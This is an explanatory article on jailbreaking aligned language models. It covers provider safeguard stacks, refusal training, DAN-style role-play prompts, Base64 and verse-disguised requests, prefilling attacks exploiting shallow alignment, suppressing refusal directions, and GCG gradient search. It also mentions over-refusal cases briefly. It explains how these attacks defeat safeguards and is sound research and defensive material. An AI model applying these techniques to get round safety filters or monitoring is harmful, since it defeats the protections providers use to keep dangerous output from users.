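# Jailbreaks of aligned language models and the reliability of safeguards against harmful content

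## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it gets past

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public as chat assistants, and each company has a policy on what its models may not help with, such as malware or fraud. Developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse requests that the policy prohibits. A model trained this way is called an aligned language model. Providers also add filters, monitoring and access rules. These measures and the refusal training are all safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent.

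The word "jailbreak" comes from consumer electronics, where iPhone owners used it for removing the restrictions Apple had built into the phone. It may go back further, to the "jails" that confine a program to one part of a Unix computer. A jailbreak of a language model gets past the provider's own rules, so its output need not be dangerous in itself, and a trick that breaks none of those rules is not a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting the standing instructions that steer its Claude models, because it publishes them itself.

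### One request through a provider's system

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for them. Providers arrange their safeguards differently, but Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same main stages in their published accounts.

The safeguards a user meets depend partly on their account. Anthropic exempts some users from certain output filters after staff manually check that the organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. The person in this example has an ordinary account with the standard protections.

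The **system prompt** is a block of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's message. It is written by the operator of the service, which may be the provider or a business that builds on the provider's model. The model receives the instructions and the request as one run of text, and the instructions make some replies more likely than others. The system prompt cannot inspect or block anything itself. Providers can add to it in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that inserts extra instructions when a user seems to be trying to generate spam or malware.

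**Input filter.** A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, labels each request as allowed or blocked. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. Ransomware is an easy case, since Anthropic lists it among the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers should always block. A request to search a program for security flaws is harder to classify, because people who defend software and people who attack it both need to do this. For Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to block a request unless it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and acknowledges that this approach produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and an older model handles the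 request.

The **trained model** generates a reply if the request gets past the input filter, perhaps because the user has disguised it. Its input is the whole conversation so far, including the system prompt. A refusal is text the model generates like any other reply, and no separate mechanism inside the model decides whether to refuse.

An **output filter** is another classifier that checks what the model has written and can stop the reply before the user has all of it. A request for ransomware can look innocent to the input filter, but the working code has to appear somewhere in the answer, unless the user has also persuaded the model to disguise the answer.

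**Monitoring and account action.** The safeguards described so far deal with a single exchange, but later analysis covers many, so it can detect a user who spreads a project over dozens of innocuous questions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes thresholds that trigger automatic action, with human reviewers for doubtful cases. The consequences range from a warning to closing the account. Monitoring requires records, and for Fable 5 Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this change causes real problems with customers. Monitoring happens too late to take back an answer, but it can help stop the next one and show engineers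 which gap to close.

Security engineers call this stacking of imperfect safeguards defence in depth. To jailbreak a model on its own, an attacker only has to get it to answer. Against the full system, the attacker also has to get the exchange past the input and output filters, and then avoid notice for long enough to use the technique again.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. After this phase, it has no particular tendency to refuse and continues whatever text it receives. Developers change this in two steps.

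In the first step, supervised training, people (or other models) write example requests, each with the reply the model should give. If the request is for ransomware, the reply is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the example replies more probable.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred replies higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,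 or RLHF. In the variant with AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters and compares the replies against written principles, which costs less and covers more cases.

Raters can also give needless refusals a lower score. Without this penalty, the model would learn that refusing is always safe and would refuse harmless questions, an error known as over-refusal. For example, Anthropic worked with the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine so that Claude would discuss self-harm with care instead of refusing to talk about it.

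Training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but the probability of a refusal can be much lower for unfamiliar inputs. Since chat services normally pick each token with some randomness, a model can also refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Providers therefore report refusal as a rate. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests that OpenAI built and ran itself, GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain for the training, but the model still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

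An older experiment suggests how much refusal training contributes. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, at first without a jailbreak. Dolly, an open model without RLHF, answered 86 per cent of the time. The four models with RLHF answered between 41 per cent (the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT) and 60 per cent (ChatGLM) of the time. Vicuna, which had no RLHF but was trained on the outputs of a model that did, answered 48 per cent of the time. Dolly, Vicuna and ChatGLM are similar in size, so size does not explain the gap, although the models differ in other ways. Refusal training clearly had an effect, but it left much of the policy unenforced.

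### What falls outside the definition

Prompt injection is the attack that people most often confuse with jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an email, to act against the user or the operator. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection, complained on his own site in March 2024 that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection targets applications that join a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text, and jailbreaking targets the model's own safety measures.

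Usage of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" has not settled, and the two kinds of attack overlap in practice. The security firm Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. In a survey of attacks on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that definition, a hidden line in a web page that makes an assistant recommend a certain hotel would be only an injection, while one that makes it write malware would also be a jailbreak.

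A jailbreak works through the input alone and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With an open-weight model, anyone can also download the weights and train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove its tendency to refuse. People run their copies on their own machines, without a provider's filters or an account that could be closed, so improvements to those filters don't affect the copies.

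Some harmful uses don't require bypassing any safeguard. The same scan for software flaws can help a company repair its systems or an attacker break into them, and Anthropic says it does not intend to block all such work. The Dolly result is a simpler example, because a model that answers nearly everything has few safeguards to bypass. A harmful output is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak until someone has made the same request plainly and failed to get that output.

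### Who attacks, and how much a jailbreak opens

Researchers sort attacks by the access they need. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and so calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies, as any customer does. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access, while the commercial models of OpenAI and Anthropic give the public black-box access. Some interfaces fall in between because they also return figures, such as the probability of each token, that an attacker can use as a guide. Mia and colleagues note that a black-box attacker may still use other models to help with the attack.

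Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, so an attacker needs a new one for a different request. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which only get answers that the safeguards block as a safety margin and that are probably harmless. The company said it aimed for any narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 to give an attacker little and for any universal one to take extensive resources to find. It did not aim to eliminate jailbreaks entirely because, in its judgement, every safeguard in the industry has narrow ones. Anthropic was defending its product against a government order when it made that judgement, though it was also conceding a weakness in the product.

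### From shared prompts to automated search

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that got around its refusals. The best-known prompt told the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who supposedly didn't have to follow the rules. Shen and colleagues found the earliest example in their collection on Reddit, dated 8 January 2023. A month later, variants had reached other forums.

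Shen and colleagues compiled the fullest record of jailbreaks from that period. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79 per cent did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups of near-copies. The large groups combined role-play with claims of special privileges, fictional settings and deception. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

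The researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They tried each one with each of the 390 forbidden questions five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model answered the question. On GPT-3.5, the average was 69 per cent and the best prompt reached 99.8 per cent. Five prompts exceeded 95 per cent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of those had been online for over 240 days.

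GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the questions with no jailbreak, so a typical prompt accounts for 28 percentage points of the average. On some topics the prompts lowered the share of questions answered, because the model stayed in a character who had no interest in the question. The choice of topics also inflates the results. The 13 categories came from OpenAI's policy at the time and included legal opinions and financial advice as well as malware. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticises them as driven by policy rather than security. These caveats do less to explain the near-perfect score of the best prompts.

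OpenAI responded, and in the version of ChatGPT it released on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than one time in ten. But light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48 to 86 per cent, so the fix seems to have depended heavily on familiar wording. All of these models are long out of date, and the figures do not measure how well the systems of 2026 resist jailbreaks.

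Writing jailbreak prompts by hand takes time and some ingenuity, and researchers soon began automating the work. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, then introduced a prototype that generated them. The automated attacks that followed fall into a few main families. Gradient-based attacks, which need white-box access, repeatedly calculate which changes to the input would make a harmful reply more probable, until the model produces one. Other attacks use only the chat interface. In some, an attacker model writes prompts and revises them based on the target's replies, often with a judge model to score the results. In others, a program mutates existing prompts or spreads the request over a long conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey with finer categories, lists seven types and groups gradient methods with attacks that exploit any other signal a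 system exposes, including the scores of its own safety classifiers.

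## Why safety training can be bypassed

Role-play prompts written by hand look nothing like strings found by a search program, yet both can get models to answer requests they were trained to refuse. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in the training itself. Some study the training goals and examples, while others study the wording of the replies or the calculations inside the network. Researchers have also argued mathematically that some way around the safeguards must exist, however much training a model receives.

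### Helpfulness against refusal

Much later research starts from *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), which proposes two ways safety training fails. One, called competing objectives, arises because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse prohibited requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by writing a request where refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model's tendency to help can then outweigh its tendency to refuse.

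One jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic acceptance. An instruction about opening words is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun this way, a refusal is unlikely to follow because that sequence is rare in the pre-training data.

Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 32 harmful requests, each with an instruction to begin the reply with a set opening, and it answered 7. When they changed the required opening to a neutral greeting, GPT-4 answered 2, and with no attack at all it answered 1. In another attack, they set rules for the wording of the reply that excluded the usual refusal phrases. GPT-4 answered 8 requests under those rules and none when the researchers reversed them. The numbers are small, but the controls make it unlikely that the attacks worked just because the prompts were longer or stranger.

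"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that a larger model would still have a conflict between refusing harmful requests and its other training objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers reward. RLHF usually penalises drift from the starting model, so even safety training has to balance teaching refusal against preserving the model's earlier habits.

### Abilities that refusal training does not reach

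The other failure mode in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a vast range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. A model therefore acquires many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a harmful request depends on one of these abilities, the model may understand the request and answer it instead of refusing.

The paper's main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pre-training, and this ability made it easier to attack in this way than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the requests were in Base64 and asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 per cent and mostly failed to understand what the user wanted.

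With only black-box access to the models, Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged. They took 32 requests from the red-teaming material of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies already knew that their models should refuse them. The strongest single attack on GPT-4 combined several simple ones and succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests, while the strongest on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84 per cent. For every request and every model, at least one method worked. The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 96 per cent of them for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude.

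People labelled these results by hand and counted any on-topic answer, without checking whether it was accurate or useful. The percentages therefore measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much harm a user could have done. The models are also long out of date.

In the experiment, Claude v1.3 withstood nearly all of the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. That training also caused some over-refusal: the model refused a harmless request when the researchers put it in the same role-play. It remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

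The evidence for both failure modes was indirect, because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. They correctly predicted that certain kinds of prompts would work, but other causes could produce the same pattern. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described this explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for the failures as not sufficiently understood.

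### Harmful requests in verse

In a more recent test of mismatched generalisation, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as poems. They tested 25 models from nine providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using black-box access and sending each poem once, with no follow-up. The Indian Express wrote that poetry had tricked 31 systems, but that figure probably comes from a later study by the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models with five other styles and no poetry.

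In one of the poetry study's two parts, the team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects that included cyberattacks and weapons. On average, the models gave an unsafe answer 62 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, gave none. The paper's results tables do not include figures for the same 20 requests in prose, so this part cannot show how much of the effect came from the verse.

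In the other part, which is a better test, the team took 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had another language model turn each one into a poem. The requests got unsafe answers 8 per cent of the time in prose and 43 per cent of the time in verse. The difference varied widely between providers. The rate rose from 10 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek's models, from 1.8 to 8.7 per cent for OpenAI's and from 2.1 to 5.2 per cent for Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose.

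Three judge models labelled the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The team acknowledges that judge models tend to call too many replies unsafe, but believes its own figures are too low. A general bias would raise the figures for both prose and verse, so it could not easily produce a fivefold difference between them.

A poem keeps the aim of the request and changes its form, so mismatched generalisation predicts a large rise. It is less clear which part of the form matters, because the study does not separate metre from metaphor. The model that rewrote the requests had to use imagery, metaphor or rhythm, with five of the team's own poems as style guides. A metaphor may hide a dangerous word that the target model would otherwise have reacted to. The low figures for Anthropic and OpenAI show that safety training can cover verse, though some providers' training evidently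 carried over to it much better than others'.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poems, as they should be if greater ability creates new weaknesses. In the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave unsafe answers to 1.5 per cent of the converted requests and the largest to 6.1 per cent. But in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family the smaller model had the higher rate, at 23 per cent against 9 per cent, and Google's three models had almost the same rate. In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues hid harmful requests in 40 short stories and asked 26 models to analyse them. The attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average, with no clear effect of model size. Wei and colleagues were right that an attack can require a capable model, but among models that can all read a poem or a story, the provider's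 training seems to matter more than size.

The 31-model benchmark covers a wider range of styles, including imitations of theological debate and bureaucratic language. Galisai and colleagues report a success rate of about 4 per cent for the original requests and 55 per cent for the rewritten ones. Even the lowest rate for any provider's models, Anthropic's, was 17 per cent for the rewritten requests. However, both follow-ups ask the model to carry out a scholarly task on the disguised text, which also sets its helpfulness against its refusal training. Their results support the general claim that refusals depend on wording, but they do not isolate mismatched generalisation as well as the converted poems do.

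### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that models rarely switch to refusing once they have begun to comply, because refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. It makes attacks that dictate the opening of a reply much more effective.

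Refusals tend to start in the same way. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Text that opens like a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary documents before it has any safety training. Qi and colleagues showed this with the pre-trained version of Llama-2, which gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests. When they supplied the first words of a refusal for the model to continue, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies.

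To see whether this had happened, the team compared two aligned models with the pre-trained models from which their developers had made them. For each request they had a harmful answer already written. They gave both versions of a model the request and the answer up to a certain position, then compared the probabilities that each version assigned to the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

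D(k) = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability the aligned model gives to token v at position k of the answer, q(v) is the probability the pre-trained model gives to the same token, and the sum runs over every token the models can produce. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, D(k) was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the pre-trained model would.

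Ordinary safety tests can miss this weakness. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training brings the first factor close to zero, the harmful answer almost never appears in testing, even if the second factor has hardly changed. An attacker who can supply the first few tokens can then often get the model to continue. When Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer into Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply, the model went on to produce harmful content 42 per cent of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57 per cent. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can insert tokens like this, and Anthropic's commercial interface also allowed it at the time.

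The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not start to explain how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores replies that the model itself writes, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful opening to be penalised.

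Qi and colleagues propose adding the examples that safety training lacks, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They wrote 256 of these, with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies. After this extra training, inserting 40 tokens succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent. Varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words succeeded on 11 per cent of the same set of requests, down from 55 per cent. The success rate of a gradient-based attack fell less, from 37 to 18 per cent. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped by about two percentage points.

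These are large gains for 256 examples, though the experiment tested only one small model against existing attacks. An adaptive attack, designed around the repair, might do better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later training method based on the same idea. Averaged over three models, it suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

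Shallow alignment may also explain why a little retraining can remove a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 88 per cent after six updates to the weights. The probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer changed most. When the team held those probabilities close to their original values during a similar attack, the share rose to only 4.6 per cent. A company that lets customers retrain its model on the company's servers could impose this restriction, but people who train their own copy of an open-weight model can leave it out.

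### What changes inside the network

While the work on first tokens concerns what a model writes, other researchers study how the network produces it. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, and many researchers think models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions.

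In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended largely on a single direction in the model's activations. Suppressing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests but left most of their other abilities intact. When the researchers strengthened it instead, the models refused harmless requests, such as when a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

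An attacker needs white-box access to interfere with activations directly, so this cannot be done to a commercial model through its chat interface. But Arditi and colleagues found that some attacks that use only the prompt, with strings produced by gradient search, weaken the signal along the same direction. This suggests that a prompt can have much the same effect inside the network as direct interference.

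The word "single" in the title of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* was too strong. In the paper's own tests, the largest Llama-2 model answered 63 per cent of harmful requests with the direction removed, but only 4 per cent when it also had its default system prompt, so something else was supporting its refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal depends on families of directions, which span up to five dimensions in every model tested.

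*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that were incomplete or that the model had no means of carrying out. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were almost at right angles. But strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

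Suppressing a direction had less uniform effects. Suppressing the one associated with safety made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while the model still declined 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or impossible for it to fulfil. Refusal therefore has several parts, but the parts that deal with harmful content are connected closely enough to fail together. The later papers correct the original finding, but they do not suggest that the safeguard is much more robust.

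A model might refuse less often because it no longer represents a request as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the sign of harmfulness in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, yet they fail to produce a refusal.

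If refusal fails easily because it depends on a small part of the network, spreading it more widely during training could make it more robust. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) retrained four models while gradually switching off the units their safe behaviour most depended on, so that other parts of the network had to take over. They report that the new models were harder to attack through their activations and also resisted a range of ordinary black-box jailbreaks that were not used in the training. For some attacks, the success rate fell by as much as 90 per cent. The black-box result suggests that the concentration of refusal in a small part of the network contributes to prompt-based jailbreaks too. They do not claim that the method withstands an attacker who retrains the model.

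### Whether a way round must always exist

Better training might reduce all of the faults described above. But according to two theoretical arguments, some weakness would remain whatever developers did.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. They assume that training has made the bad source improbable without removing it entirely. They also assume that some sentences are more typical of the bad source than of the good one. Each such sentence in the prompt then counts as evidence that the text comes from the bad source, and the model's predictions shift accordingly. In simplified form:

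odds of bad behaviour after n sentences = starting odds × rⁿ

where r, a number greater than 1, is how much more typical each sentence is of the bad source. However small the starting odds are, a long enough prompt makes the bad behaviour likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a behaviour start at one in a million and each sentence an attacker adds doubles them. About 20 sentences then bring the odds to even. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about ten more sentences. On these assumptions, making a behaviour rarer in ordinary use gives little protection against a determined user.

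The argument depends heavily on r. Training might teach a model to give little weight to what a user's text suggests about how it should behave. This would bring r close to 1 and make the necessary prompt extremely long, possibly longer than the model can process at once. The argument also assumes that real models behave like a mixture of two fixed sources, which is a reasonable description of prompts that draw a model into a character.

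Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues more broadly in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI disregard them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic built on a limited set of axioms leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Vassilev treats guardrails as a similar system, whose finitely many rules cannot settle every case because human language offers unlimited ways to express a harmful intention. He concludes that adding rules doesn't remove this limitation, since the larger set is still finite.

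This result can apply only to systems that also have to give useful answers, because no prompt can get a harmful answer out of a system that refuses every request. The difficulty comes from having to separate good requests from bad ones in unrestricted language. Nobody wants a model that always refuses, but a provider can trade some usefulness for safety.

Neither argument shows how to find a prompt that works, and the strength of a safeguard depends on how long an attacker would need to find one. One model might comply with a tenth of the disguised requests that people try, and another with one in a trillion. The proofs do not distinguish between these models, because some prompt defeats each of them. They also do not show that a working prompt will stay secret or keep working after the provider discovers it.

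Vassilev accepts this and therefore recommends constant red-teaming, updates for every newly discovered attack, and preparations to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a successful attack take more resources than attackers have. A provider that followed his advice would judge its safeguards by measuring how much effort it takes to break them, and would stop promising that they are unbreakable.

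### What more training can be expected to do

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe the same failure at different points. For example, an instruction that makes a model begin its reply with agreement sets helpfulness against refusal. Shallow alignment explains why the model does not recover a few words later, and the model's activations could show whether the refusal signal was weak from the start. The mathematical arguments are not needed to explain this failure, and they would hold even if training removed all of these faults.

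Researchers disagree about whether a model that answers a disguised request has failed to recognize the harm. Galisai and colleagues think that familiar wording triggers refusals and that models lack a deep understanding of harm. The work on separate directions suggests that, at least for some jailbreaks, the network has registered the harm and the failure comes later. Each explanation could be true of different attacks. Settling this for poetry would require checking whether signs of harmfulness still appear in a model's activations when it reads a harmful poem. Bisconti and colleagues propose research of this kind but treat the cause as unexplained.

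The right training depends on why the model complies with a harmful request. If it fails to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, it needs a wider variety of harmful examples, and each new ability may create another gap. If it recognises the harm but complies anyway, training on examples in every literary style would be inefficient. Developers would do better to strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal, or to read the model's internal signal of harm directly and stop the reply.

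Of the explanations, competing objectives gives the least reason to expect more of the same training to help, because the rewards would still conflict. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to introduce human values during pre-training to resolve the conflict fully. The repair by Qi and colleagues is some evidence against this, because a few hundred unusual training examples greatly weakened attacks that exploit the conflict through the opening of a reply. However, nearly a fifth of the gradient-based attacks still succeeded against their model.

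Recent results also suggest that safety training has not reached its limit. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests than its predecessor did, and the poetry study found more than a tenfold difference between the best and worst providers. Wolf and colleagues' argument allows for such progress, but they predict that long, carefully built prompts will undo much of it. Vassilev argues only that the success rate of attacks will never reach zero for a model that remains useful.

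## Attack search that uses the model's own gradients

Anyone with access to a model's weights can use a program to search for a jailbreak. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a short string of text after it, which the program keeps changing until the model no longer refuses.

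Few researchers expected gradient-based search to work well. Earlier in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and others had reported that automatic search could not reliably break aligned models that take only text. Carlini then joined the team that developed GCG, which combined ideas from older methods and made fairly small changes to them.

### The quantity the search lowers

A search program needs a number that shows whether it is getting closer to success. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. For each request they wrote a compliant opening, in which the model accepts the request and restates it. The program then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening, a quantity known as the loss:

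L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the harmful request, s is the added text and y is the compliant opening. The search changes only s. The probability p(y | x, s) is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the text before it.

Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. The whole opening then has a probability of about 0.001, and the loss is 6.9. If different added text raises each token's probability to about 0.91, the probability of the opening rises to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.9. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its response this way.

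The logarithm helps because the probability is usually tiny at the start. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty. The program can therefore measure progress long before the model first complies.

The researchers aimed the search at the opening of a harmful answer rather than a complete one. Most requests have many possible answers, so they would have had to pick one that the model might be unlikely to give. The added text would also have suited only that request, and they wanted text that worked for many.

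An opening is usually enough because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which is called shallow alignment. A model that has agreed to explain something therefore usually goes on to explain it. The opening also has to restate the request, because otherwise the program could lower the loss with text that makes the model agree to a different, harmless task.

### What the gradient can and cannot tell the program

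A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates its predictions from them. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change for a small change in each number. A program with access to the model's weights can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. It can then estimate, for every position in the added text, how much each token in the model's vocabulary would raise or lower the loss if placed there.

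In an image, an attacker can follow such slopes directly by making a pixel slightly brighter. Text is discrete, so the program must either replace a whole token or leave it alone. Replacing a token is a large jump, and the slope at the starting point can give a very inaccurate estimate of the result.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. The program takes a random sample from the shortlist, runs the model on each candidate text and calculates the actual loss. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the process. Suppose the gradient predicts that one replacement would lower the loss by 2 and another by 1.5. If tests show that the first raises the loss by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.8, the program keeps the second. The method is called "greedy" because it keeps the best candidate tested at each step, even if a worse one would have led to a lower loss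 later.

These tests account for most of the computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations across two models. They estimated that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

To make the added text universal, the program sums the losses for many requests and looks for one text that lowers the total. It can also sum losses across several models. Zou and colleagues hoped that text that worked on several models would also work on models whose weights they could not read.

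### The results of 2023

The team built AdvBench to test its attacks. It contains 500 harmful statements and 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An attack on a statement succeeded only if the model reproduced the statement word for word. An attack on an instruction succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and a human sometimes had to judge whether it had.

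The team first attacked two open models directly, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG got Vicuna to reproduce 88 per cent of the statements tested and Llama-2 to reproduce 57 per cent. AutoPrompt, a gradient method from 2020, reached 25 and 3 per cent. It differs mainly in choosing a position in the text first and testing replacements only there, while GCG considers every position in each round.

In the universal version of the attack, the researchers searched for a single text that worked on 25 harmful instructions and then added it to 100 new ones. Vicuna complied with 98 per cent of the new instructions and Llama-2 with 84 per cent. Llama-2 had complied with only 56 per cent when the program searched for a separate text for each instruction.

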